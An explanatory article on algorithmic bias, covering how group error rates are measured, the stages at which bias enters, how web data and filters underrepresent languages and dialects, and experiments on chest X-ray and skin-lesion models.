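# Algorithmic bias from unrepresentative training data and discriminatory outcomes in AI systems

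## How bias in an AI system is defined and measured

Algorithmic bias means inaccurate, unequal or unjust results that a computer system produces for people according to their race, gender or some other attribute. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane defines it similarly broadly and notes that people also use the term as shorthand for problems at any stage from framing the task to using the finished system. Birhane reports that some scholars therefore dislike the term, complaining that it makes racism or misogyny look like an accidental software fault for which nobody is responsible.

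Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies rely on automated decision systems, which are software that makes a decision about a person or supplies a score that an official or employer uses to decide. When such a system treats groups unequally, a common explanation is that it learned from unrepresentative data, meaning records in which some groups hardly appear. That explanation is sometimes right, but checking it requires some understanding of how a system learns and how to measure its mistakes.

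"Bias" also has an older, narrower meaning in statistics, where an estimate is biased if it is off in one direction on average. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) mostly avoid the social sense of the word in *Fairness and Machine Learning* to prevent confusion. Their *Introduction* illustrates the statistical sense with delivery estimates that run a few hours early, an error that can be the same for everybody.

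### From examples to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) follows an imaginary loan-approval system from data collection to use. The team building it chooses a population, say the residents of one state, and gathers records on some of them. Each record becomes an example that pairs facts about a person, such as income, occupation and debts, with a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. If the label is whether the person defaulted on an earlier loan, the bank has it only for people it chose to lend to, a limitation researchers call selective labels. With 1,000 examples, the team might train on 600, use 100 to compare versions of the model and keep 300 for a final test.

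A model is a formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the formula on every example, compares the output with the label, computes a penalty for the mismatch (the "loss") and adjusts the numbers to reduce the average loss. If the label y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and r(x) is the model's score for a person with characteristics x, one simple choice is to minimise the average of (r(x) − y)² over all the examples. Each example counts equally, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples contributes a tenth of the terms, and a model can reach a low average loss while fitting that group badly.

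With unlimited data, the best possible score under this rule would be the true proportion of people with characteristics x who default. Most combinations of characteristics never occur in a real data set, so the model has to generalise from people who are similar in some respects.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system acts, in this case by refusing the loan. The *Classification* chapter of the same textbook shows that a threshold of one half gives the fewest mistakes when both kinds of mistake cost the same, but they rarely do. Suppose a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a sound borrower. For an applicant with default risk r, lending then costs 4r on average and refusing costs 1 − r, so the bank does better to refuse once r passes 0.2. An applicant with a risk of 0.3 gets the loan under the first threshold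 but not the second, even though the model and its training data are identical, because people judged the costs differently.

### Measuring the mistakes

A "positive" is a case of whatever the model looks for, whether or not it is desirable. For the bank, a positive is a default. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, which here is the percentage of people who would have repaid that it marks as defaulters. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses, or the percentage of people who would have defaulted that it passes. An auditor computes both rates separately for each group.

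The false positive rate is the share of harmless people who are flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of *flagged* people who turn out to be harmless, which has a different denominator and can be a very different number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* calls the second quantity the false positive rate.

The base rate is how common an outcome is in a group, and it can make accuracy, the share of correct predictions, misleading. If 2 borrowers in 100 default, a model that approves everyone is 98% accurate but misses every default, so its false negative rate is 100%.

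Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a smaller group. Suppose a system classifies 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and gets 97% of A and 77% of B right. It is correct for 950 of the 1,000 people (873 plus 77), so a vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. Yet a member of B is almost eight times as likely as a member of A to get a wrong answer (23% against 3%), and group B accounts for 23 of the 50 mistakes despite being only a tenth of the people.

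Reporting accuracy by group shows the gap but not what kind of mistake lies behind it. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in group B have the outcome, a base rate of 40%. The system makes 23 mistakes in this group, so its accuracy is 77%. If those mistakes are 20 missed cases and 3 false alarms, the false negative rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 5%. If they are 3 missed cases and 20 false alarms, accuracy is the same, but the rates are 7.5% and 33%.

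Whether false positives or false negatives are worse depends on what happens to the people the system flags. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a score that predicts crime. False positives are the worse mistake if a high score leads to prison, but a group with many of them has much less to complain about if it leads to an offer of helpful services. Raising the threshold for a high score reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

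Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if a given value corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. Teaching notes from the University of Toronto describe this as "a 7 out of 10, whoever you are". A stricter version also requires the probability to match the number, so that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 go on to have the outcome. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot have both calibration and equal error rates, a conflict that became famous through criminal-risk scores.

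### A disparity, its cause and discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors. An outsider with the right records can establish a disparity without knowing how the system works. Measuring it does not establish its cause or whether anyone has done something wrong. In public debate about AI, people often conflate the disparity, its cause and any wrongdoing.

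Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show that bias can have different causes. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the data had too few examples of women's heart attacks, so she collects more and retrains the model, which then improves for women. In the second, a colleague is building a model to rate job applicants from their résumés, using human assessors' ratings as the label. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the results don't change because the problem is in the label. If assessors undervalue women, the ratings for the added women will be too low as well.

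The story is an illustration, not evidence about real systems, but it suggests a test. If a shortage of data caused a gap, adding well-labelled examples of the missing group should narrow it. If the gap doesn't narrow, that suggests another cause, but not conclusively, because the group may need far more examples than anyone has added.

Error rates alone cannot determine whether a disparity amounts to discrimination. Barocas and colleagues describe discrimination as wrongful consideration of membership in groups that have suffered unjustified and systematic ill-treatment. They suggest asking whether a disparity is justified and whether it is harmful. For example, if a shop offered free delivery only in postcodes ending in an odd digit, customers in all other postcodes would be excluded, but hardly anyone would object.

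The law commonly distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as refusing a woman a loan because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, such as setting a minimum height for a job that does not require tall people. The rough equivalents in American law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Legal duties differ between countries and sectors, but indirect discrimination does not generally depend on bad intent or flawed data.

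Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not protect against bias, because other inputs can act as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something else. One visited website is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a long browsing history can be strong evidence. A model trained without a column for sex can therefore produce nearly the same outputs as a model trained with one.

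Some philosophers treat certain statistical measures as part of what fairness *is*. Brian Hedden, for example, regards calibration within groups as necessary for fairness. Deborah Hellman, more cautiously, argues that a different balance of false positives and false negatives in two groups suggests unfairness but does not constitute it, because the balance also depends on the base rates. Her caution seems right for anyone reading an audit, since a disparity is a good reason to investigate but may have a defensible explanation.

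### Seven places where a gap can start

Suresh and Guttag sort the possible causes of bias by the stage at which they enter. They also write the process as a chain of functions, which helps show which steps a given remedy can affect. A sampling step, *s*, selects some people from the population. Two measuring steps, *r* and *t*, turn their real characteristics and real outcomes into recorded inputs and labels. Training produces the model, *f*. An evaluation step, *k*, measures how well the model performs, and a last step, *h*, turns its output into a decision about someone.

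Historical bias comes from injustice that exists before any data is collected, so even complete and accurate records can reflect it. *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2023), written for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a credit model built on accurate records, which may offer women less credit because they have historically earned less than men. Philosophers disagree about whether a lender who acts on accurate figures wrongs anyone. Hellman holds that there is a reason against a decision if it would carry an old injustice into a new area, though other reasons can outweigh it.

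Representation bias is a mismatch between the make-up of the training data and the people on whom the system is used, so that some groups are underrepresented or absent. It arises in the sampling step, *s*, or in the choice of population to sample. If a company advertises mainly in white neighbourhoods and then trains a model on its customers, the model will have little data on people elsewhere in the city. A data set can also become unrepresentative with age. Records that matched Boston's population thirty years ago probably do not match it now.

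Suresh and Guttag also count some data as biased even when the sampling was perfect. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a faithful sample will contain few of them. "Representative" can mean that the data mirror the population, or that they include enough of each group for the model to work equally well for all. A training set of 900 people from group A and 100 from group B might match the population's proportions exactly but include too few people from B for the model to work as well for them.

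Measurement bias enters through *r* and *t* when a proxy is inaccurate, or less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose workers at two factory sites are equally careful, but inspectors visit one site twice as often. The inspectors will record more errors there, and a model that treats recorded errors as a measure of quality will rate those workers lower. If managers respond with still more inspections, they create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions determine which data are collected next.

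Aggregation bias comes from fitting a single model to groups for whom the same input means different things. An emoji that is a threat among one set of teenagers may be a joke among another, so a single content filter for both will misclassify some messages from at least one group.

Learning bias occurs when training choices widen a gap already latent in the data. For example, when engineers shrink a model to fit on a phone, its limited capacity means it retains mostly the frequent patterns, so it performs worse for people whose data follow unusual ones.

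Evaluation bias belongs to *k*. A company that tests its voice assistant only on recordings of young adults will not find out how badly the product works for older people. The harm spreads when a whole field competes on the same unbalanced test set, because everyone then has a reason to improve results for the groups that the set overrepresents. Reporting only the 95% in the example above is a version of the same mistake.

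Deployment bias arises in *h*, once the model is in use, and can occur even if the model is as accurate as its makers promised. A school might buy a score designed to find pupils who need tutoring and then use it to decide whom to admit. Or its staff might approve whatever the model recommends, a habit known as automation bias.

"Unrepresentative data" is therefore only one of the seven links. Bartoletti and Xenidis, who adopt most of the framework but leave out learning bias, stress that data sets are not the only source of bias, and Birhane criticises the habit of treating data as the sole cause. This does not show that the other links cause bias more often. The framework lists possible sources without counting how often each occurs, and its categories overlap. For example, shrinking a model does the most harm to groups that were already scarce in the data.

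The functions show why a team has to diagnose the source of bias before choosing a remedy. Collecting records on more people changes *s* but not *r* or *t*, so a biased label stays biased. Choosing a better label does nothing for people who are missing from the data. Historical bias is a partial exception, because a team can deliberately over-sample or under-sample so that the training set differs from the population and does not reproduce the old pattern.

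## How groups come to be missing from training data

Whether a group counts as missing from a data set depends on how much of the data it should make up. People who call data "representative" may mean that the data mirror the general population, mirror the people on whom the system will be used, or contain equal numbers from every group. The same data can meet one of these standards and fail another.

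How much English a chatbot's training text should contain depends on whom or what the text is meant to represent. English has about 18% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), so text that matched the world's population would be about 18% English. Chatbot users are a different population. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and found that 76.3% of the prompts were in English. If every language had an equal share, English would make up about 0.013% of the text, based on the 7,934 languages covered by data sets on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share them.

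Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models, is about 42% English. That is more than twice the share that would match the world's speakers, and thousands of times the share English would have if every language had an equal share. But it is not much more than half the share that would match Arena's visitors.

Matching data to current users can carry past exclusion into the target, even though it seems the most practical standard. People use products that work for them, so Arena's visitors may write in English partly because the models are best at it. Zahra and colleagues instead compare them with internet users, 25.9% of whom speak English, according to an International Telecommunication Union estimate. Internet users seem a better guide to who might use a chatbot that worked equally well for everyone.

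### Taking what the web offers

Developers mostly gather training data by convenience sampling, which means taking whatever is easiest to get. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled web pictures, became a standard resource for image recognition in the 2010s. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues traced where its pictures came from in *No Classification without Representation* (2017). About 45% of those they could place came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India, the two most populous countries at the time.

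Today's collections are far larger but have a similar skew. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) profiled three image collections that developers use to train image generators and other models. They selected English captions mentioning any of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a flag. A language model then matched place names in the captions to countries using a geographical database, and a classifier discarded pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures that could be matched to a country. Africa, home to nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. These figures exclude the more than half of captions that named no place.

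Some of this imbalance comes from using English captions. In the Spanish captions from one of the collections, South America's share was 26.4%. A developer who keeps only the English part of a web archive therefore loses most of the data from South America without choosing to exclude the region.

The number of houses, cars and beaches in a country does not fully explain how many pictures of them come from there. Basu and colleagues compared the pictures with real-world statistics for eight of the 20 things. On average, about a third of countries had less than two-thirds of the pictures that their real share would justify, and another third had more than one and a half times as many.

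Web text is similarly lopsided. Common Crawl acknowledges that its web archive has always been biased towards English, but the other languages are not represented in proportion to their speakers either. Czech makes up 1.15% of the archive and Arabic 0.65%, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models, although Arabic has many times more speakers. In FineWeb-2, a large training corpus of text in languages other than English, Czech makes up 1.37% of the documents listed in *Apertus* (2025) and Standard Arabic 1.26%.

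Developers add to the web's bias towards English by choosing training text that contains an even higher proportion of it. Few publish the make-up of that text, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having openly available models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and identifying the language of every passage. This assumes that a model's spontaneous output resembles its training data. The models produced a much higher proportion of English than the web pages in Common Crawl contain. The method held up reasonably well on Llama 2, for which Meta did publish a breakdown (about 90% English). The estimated ranking of languages had a correlation of about 0.8 with the published one.

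Training data also favors some varieties of English over others. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted matches for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as spellings in -ize and -ise. American forms made up 76% of the matches across 21 public data sets for the later stages of training. Six collections of basic training text were 72% to 80% American on a broader measure that also covers grammar and phrasing. This imbalance matters less than the near-absence of a whole language, since a reader in Lagos can easily follow American spelling. Dialects further from standard English are much scarcer in the data.

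### Unequal access to whatever produces the records

People who lack the means to publish a web page or see a doctor leave no web pages or medical records, so even thorough data collection misses them. Sometimes the service turns people away. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) mentions clinical protocols that exclude pregnant patients for safety reasons, which also keeps them out of the resulting data.

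The amount of recorded speech available varies greatly between languages. *WorldSpeech* (2026), which introduces a new collection of recordings, lists an earlier English collection with 44,659 hours and an Amharic one with 22. Wealth and numbers of speakers don't fully explain such differences. Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record themselves reading aloud, has 2,002 hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and only 92 of Arabic, presumably because somebody organised volunteers in Rwanda.

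For web pages, server location is a rough indicator of access. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked up 175,000 addresses from C4, an English text collection that Google researchers built from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 340, Pakistan 6 and Nigeria 3, though each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap is probably smaller, because many site owners rent servers abroad.

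Getting people online would not necessarily close such gaps. In the largest English image collection that Basu and colleagues studied, a country's number of pictures had a correlation of 0.84 with the size of its economy, but only 0.34 with its number of internet users and 0.26 with its population. Having hotels, estate agents and shops that advertise on English-language websites seems to matter more than having many internet users. Being online may not close gaps in text either. Tagalog makes up just 0.01% of Common Crawl, which *M-GATE* attributes to Filipinos' heavy use of English online.

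Other people's choices also affect who gets a record. Volunteers write the entries in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that Bengali accounted for 0.33% of the languages recorded as spoken or written in Wikidata's entries on people. Only 12.6% of the people listed as Bengali speakers were women. Bengali-speaking women are thus underrepresented by both language and sex, which a count by either alone would not show.

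### Filters that delete dialects and topics

Raw web text is full of spam, pornography and gibberish, so developers filter it before training. To build the C4 dataset, developers deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep a search engine from suggesting those words.

Dodge and colleagues compared the collection with a version that had not gone through this step. They could not know who wrote each page, so they used a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data to guess its dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of deleted pages belonged to largely sexual clusters, and other clusters concerned medicine, law and politics. Pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially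 likely to be removed. Most of the ones the researchers read were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

The word list made African American English scarcer in C4, but the dialect was already rare in the web text C4 was built from. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that it made up 0.07% of C4's documents with the list and 0.11%, or about one in 900, without it. Both versions had already passed through other filters, including a language detector that had to be 99% sure a page was in English, and those may have removed some of the dialect too. But even in RedPajama-v2, a huge collection with relatively little filtering, the share was just 0.18%.

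Newer filters have not solved the problem. Many developers now use models that score each page for quality or toxicity. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on texts in African American and mainstream English from the same collection, and 13 were more likely to discard the texts in African American English. The strictest collection they examined, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages scored as highly educational, and 0.0009% of its documents were in African American English.

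Even these tiny shares are probably overestimates. Three native speakers read about a thousand of the C4 texts that the software had classified as African American English. More than half had no features of the dialect, and many were just lists of search terms or rappers' names. In the filtered version, the readers thought 51% of the texts that did have such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. A developer could raise the dialect's share by adding more text of this kind and still teach the model little about how people speak.

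### Traits that nobody recorded

WIDER-FACE is a set of 32,203 photographs that researchers use to train and test face-detection software. It came with no information about ethnicity or sex, so nobody could tell from its records which groups it lacked. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) had one person label about half of the images by eye. Of these, 71% showed people whom the annotator perceived as White.

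This kind of information is often left out deliberately. European Union law forbids organisations to process data on ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies, and many people decline to answer such questions, with good reason. In *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, UN Special Rapporteur on racism Ashwini K.P. (2024) warns that privacy violations can expose marginalised groups to discrimination or physical danger. She also criticises persistent gaps in data broken down by race and ethnicity, which make systemic racism harder to recognise. Collecting more of this data can therefore help reveal racism, but it can also put the people it describes at risk.

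When a trait is missing from some people's records, researchers may later discard those records as incomplete. Raumanns and colleagues compared how well a model classifies skin lesions in men and women, using a Brazilian collection of 2,298 smartphone pictures as one of their test sets. They dropped 804 records that did not give the patient's sex, then every remaining lesion without a biopsy result, which left 1,179 records, or 51% of the original. Both steps were reasonable, because the comparison needed the patient's sex and a reliable diagnosis. But if clinics that keep poor records serve different patients from other clinics, discarding incomplete records makes the data less representative. Requiring a biopsy also introduces selective labels, since doctors tend to biopsy the lesions they already suspect.

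### Categories too coarse to show a subgroup

The annotator of WIDER-FACE labelled each person as Asian, Black, Indian, White or "Other". If anyone in a photograph was labelled "Other", as a Native American would be, the researchers removed the whole photograph, including everyone else in it. FairFace, an older set of face images, has seven categories, which separate East Asians from Southeast Asians and include Latino and Middle Eastern people. An audit with four categories could show good results for "Asian" faces even if hardly any were Vietnamese or Filipino.

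Finer categories make each group smaller and its measured error rate less certain. Moussi and colleagues kept to four categories, partly to keep the analysis concise. No list of categories suits every purpose, and disability is especially difficult to categorize because the word covers conditions as different as deafness and intellectual impairment.

Counting by country can also overstate how well a dataset covers a place. SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, of which 128 are about Colombia. Zahra and colleagues found that 117 of those 128 ask when a municipality was founded, and traced them to a single contributor.

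### Why a test from the same source hides the gap

Developers usually test a model on a random portion of the data that they held back from training. This helps them detect a model that has merely memorised its examples. But a random portion has about the same make-up as the whole, so any group that is scarce in the training data is about as scarce in the test data.

Overall accuracy then hides the group's errors, as it did for group B in the earlier example. If 2.1% of the test pictures come from India, as in ImageNet, a model that got every one of them wrong could still score 97.9%. A group with no pictures has no effect on the score. Reporting accuracy by country helps only if the test contains enough pictures from each country. A test of 1,000 pictures would have about 21 from India, and one more mistake would lower India's accuracy by almost five percentage points.

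To test two image classifiers that did well on standard tests, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from their own communities for labels such as "bridegroom". Both models were much less likely to recognise the Indian bridegrooms than those in the standard test sets. The model trained on ImageNet often labelled the Indian bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. The experiment may understate the problem, because people found the pictures through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and so may favour pictures that software can recognise.

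Test sets also influence what developers collect next. Deas and colleagues point out that popular language benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American English. A team that chooses its filters by benchmark score can therefore discard the dialect without lowering its score. User votes have a similar weakness when most voters write in English, as on Chatbot Arena. The 2018 *Gender Shades* audit found that lighter-skinned people made up most of the standard face recognition benchmarks.

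The remedy is a separately built test set with enough people from each group. Raumanns and colleagues used a test set with balanced groups, then tried their models on two outside collections. For dialects, researchers can go further and hold everything else constant. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models the same mathematics, logic, planning and programming problems in Standard American English and African American English, with about 300 problems in each version. Every model family she tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. Because the problems were the same, harder questions for one group could not explain the difference.

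## How missing data becomes higher error for a group

A model can make more errors on a group that is scarce in its training data for two reasons. Models are trained to minimize average error, so the model may fit the larger group in ways that make it less accurate for the smaller one. The data may also contain too few examples of the smaller group for the model to learn the patterns that matter for that group. Both effects follow from fairly simple arithmetic, but in experiments that change the make-up of the training data, the effect on a group ranges from large to none.

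### Why training favours the larger group

Since every example counts equally in training, the average loss that the model minimises is a weighted sum over the groups:

average loss = (A's share × average loss on A) + (B's share × average loss on B)

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write the overall expected loss, or "risk", for any number of groups as R = Σ γ_g R_g, where γ_g is group g's share of the population and R_g is its risk. In a training set, the weight is the group's share of the examples. Each adjustment to the model follows the slope of this sum, so each group's influence on the model is weighted by its share.

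Suppose group B makes up 5% of the data, and some change to the model would cut A's error by 1 percentage point but raise B's by 15. The average changes by 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 15 = −0.2 points, so training favours the change. It would do so for any increase in B's error below 19 points. If the groups were the same size, the limit would be 1 point. (Real training uses the loss rather than a count of errors, but the weights are the same.)

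The group with too little data can be a small subset of the group people usually count. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied software that marks written answers from the California Science Test. Only 3.76% of the answers from pupils still learning English were high-scoring, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. The software therefore learned to recognise good answers almost entirely from fluent writers, and it tended to underrate good answers by English learners.

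Such mistakes can make a model's output more unequal than its training data, which Wang and colleagues call bias amplification. Suppose scoring software is trained on human marks that give a high score to 30% of fluent pupils and 10% of English learners, a gap of 20 points. Out of every 100 fluent pupils, the software wrongly promotes 3 and demotes 2, so 31% get a high score. Out of every 100 English learners, it wrongly promotes 1 and demotes 4, so 7% get a high score. The gap is now 24 points.

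Fitting the larger group, A, raises the error for the smaller group, B, only if the model isn't flexible enough to fit both. A sufficiently flexible model can learn a separate pattern for each group and reduce both groups' errors at once, but it still needs enough examples of B to learn B's pattern.

### Learning curves for each group

A model's error on a group usually falls quickly with the first examples of that group and then more and more slowly. A common formula for this learning curve is

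group error = floor + c · n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples from the group, c sets how much error there is to remove, and α sets how fast it goes. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. With c = 2 (that is, 200%) and α = 0.5, the formula gives these errors for two different floors:

| Examples from the group | Error if the floor is 5% | Error if the floor is 12% |
|---|---|---|
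| 100 | 25% | 32% |
| 400 | 15% | 22% |
| 1,600 | 10% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 14% |

Suppose error can't fall below 5% for either group, however much data is collected, and a developer has 10,000 examples of A and 400 of B. The errors are 7% and 15%, a gap of 8 percentage points. If the developer collects four times as much data for each group, B's share stays the same, but the errors fall to 6% and 10% and the gap halves. A low share is therefore less harmful in a very large data set. But if B's error can't fall below 12%, it will be twice A's even with 10,000 examples of each.

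The exponent α determines how many more examples it takes to close a gap. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes four times as many examples if α is 0.5, but 32 times as many if α is 0.2. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to real data and got exponents of about 0.5 for pictures of animals and vehicles. For skin lesions, they got 0.20 for patients aged 55 or over and 0.13 for younger ones. They warn against taking these estimates literally, because quite different values can fit the same results.

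Their version of the formula has an extra term for the total number of examples, since data on one group can also help another, by varying amounts. In the skin-lesion data, images of older patients improved the model for younger patients, but images of younger patients barely improved it for older ones. For the animal and vehicle pictures, the model's accuracy on a group depended almost entirely on examples from that group.

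### Dividing a sample between groups

Rolf and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of training examples, matching each group's share of the sample to its share of the population generally does not minimise average error. If the groups differ only in size, the best sample share for group g is proportional to γ_g^(1/(α+1)), where γ_g is the group's population share and α describes how quickly a group's error falls as its number of examples grows. This gives small groups more than their population share.

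For a population that is 90% A and 10% B, with the learning curve above, a floor of 5% and a budget of 10,000 examples, the formula gives B about 19% of the sample. Compared with a proportional sample, B's error falls from 11.3% to 9.6%, while A's rises from 7.1% to 7.2%. The average also improves slightly, from 7.53% to 7.46%, because B has few examples and is still on the steep part of its curve, where each new example removes more error.

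Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in five data sets, covering pictures, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. Average performance barely changed over a wide middle range of mixes, even where the errors of individual groups changed considerably. In the skin-lesion data, average performance became clearly worse only when images of patients aged 55 or over made up less than about 20% of the training set. A developer who watches only the average would therefore have little reason to prefer one mix in the middle range to another.

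The exact formula is hard to use because nobody knows the learning curves in advance. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues estimated them from a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then calculated the mix that would minimise the error of the worse-off genre. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new data set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

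### Bias, variance and noise

The learning curve shows that more data removes only the part of the error above the floor. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) explains what the parts consist of. Training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same population, would produce somewhat different models. The typical prediction for each person is the one most of these models would make.

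- **Variance** is the error that arises because individual models stray from the typical prediction. It is large when there are few examples.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because even the typical prediction differs from the best one possible. This happens when the model is too simple, for example a straight line fitted to a curve.
- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the recorded facts do not settle the outcome.

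A group's expected error is the sum of noise, bias and variance, so the gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in each. Suppose group A's error is 10%, made up of 6 points of noise, 2 of bias and 2 of variance, and group B's is 22%, made up of 8, 5 and 9. The gap is 12 points, and variance accounts for 7 of them. Unlimited data would remove the variance and leave a gap of 5 points. To shrink the gap further, the developer would need a more flexible model to reduce the bias, or more facts about each person to reduce the noise.

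This assumes that the new data have the same mix of groups as the old. Changing the mix can also affect the bias part of the error. If a model is too simple to fit both groups well, increasing B's share of the data makes it fit B better and A worse.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 32,561 American census records, using a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut this gap in false negative rates by 40%, so a good part of it came from a shortage of data. But by extending the curves they had fitted to error at different training set sizes, they estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. Men had a false positive rate about 8 points higher than women, and the curves suggest that more data would leave that gap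 roughly unchanged.

Some of the remaining gap may be noise. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the category "manager" may predict men's salaries better than women's, in which case finer job categories would help more than additional records.

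Their other two tests gave different results. For predictions of how readers would rate books, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the gap in error between male and female authors. In a hospital's intensive care notes, group size was a poor guide to error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error though they made up 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients. Black patients had a very different error rate from Hispanic patients, although the two groups died in hospital about as often (10.9% against 10.3%).

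These splits are estimates, and noise is especially hard to measure. Chen and colleagues also exclude bias in the labels from their analysis. More data would not correct that bias, and testing against the same labels would not reveal it.

### Changing the mix: chest X-rays

Leaving a group out on purpose tests more directly whether missing data causes a gap. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), using 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained models to detect 14 conditions on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were from women. The sets were all the same size, and the male and female sets had the same number of cases of each condition. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and tested each model on men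 and women separately.

The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it. Models trained only on one sex did consistently worse on the other. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, the models still did significantly worse on it, on average, than when it made up 50%. Raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no further significant gain, although this doubled the number of images from that sex. The same pattern appeared in a second collection, CheXpert, and with two other types of neural network.

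That is good evidence that imbalance can cause a gap, but imbalance does not explain every gap between the sexes in chest X-rays. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) re-examined the same two collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias...?*. They used only one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred and could dominate the results. If imbalance were the only cause, models would do better on whichever sex supplied most of the training data, but for most conditions they did not. Whatever the mix of training images, models detected collapsed lungs better in men in the NIH collection, even when all the images came from women, and better in women in CheXpert.

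Women's X-rays may be harder to read, but that doesn't easily explain the gap in error between women and men. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), breast tissue can cast a shadow that hides signs of disease from human radiologists too. This would be noise in the terms above, and more images of women would not remove it. But when Weng and colleagues removed the breasts by cropping the lower two-fifths of every image, the gap remained. The gap also reverses between collections, which is hard to explain by anatomy.

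The test images seem a more likely source. When Weng and colleagues trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps for collapsed lungs appeared only in tests on the NIH images, whichever collection the training images came from. They could not identify the cause but found signs of many wrong labels, especially among images marked as healthy. Chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung, are another possible cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to report no collapsed lung in patients without a drain, apparently because they used the drain as a sign of the disease. If one sex has more drains in a collection, that alone could create a gap.

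### Skin lesions: sex and age behave differently

Raumanns and colleagues ran a similar experiment on skin lesions. They built seven training sets, ranging from all male to all female, each with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, and tested all the models on the same balanced images. The basic model did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training data. The gap disappeared when the training data had equal numbers of men and women. The model did better on women only when the training data was all female, not when it was 75% or 95% female.

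Raumanns and colleagues trained models on images of skin lesions from mostly younger patients, mostly older patients or an even spread of ages. The models always did best on patients aged 50 or under and generally worst on those over 80, even when the youngest group supplied 5% of the training images and the oldest 35%. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes obscure lesions on older skin. They ran each condition only five times and did no significance tests, so the small differences are uncertain, but the age pattern is hard to attribute to missing data.

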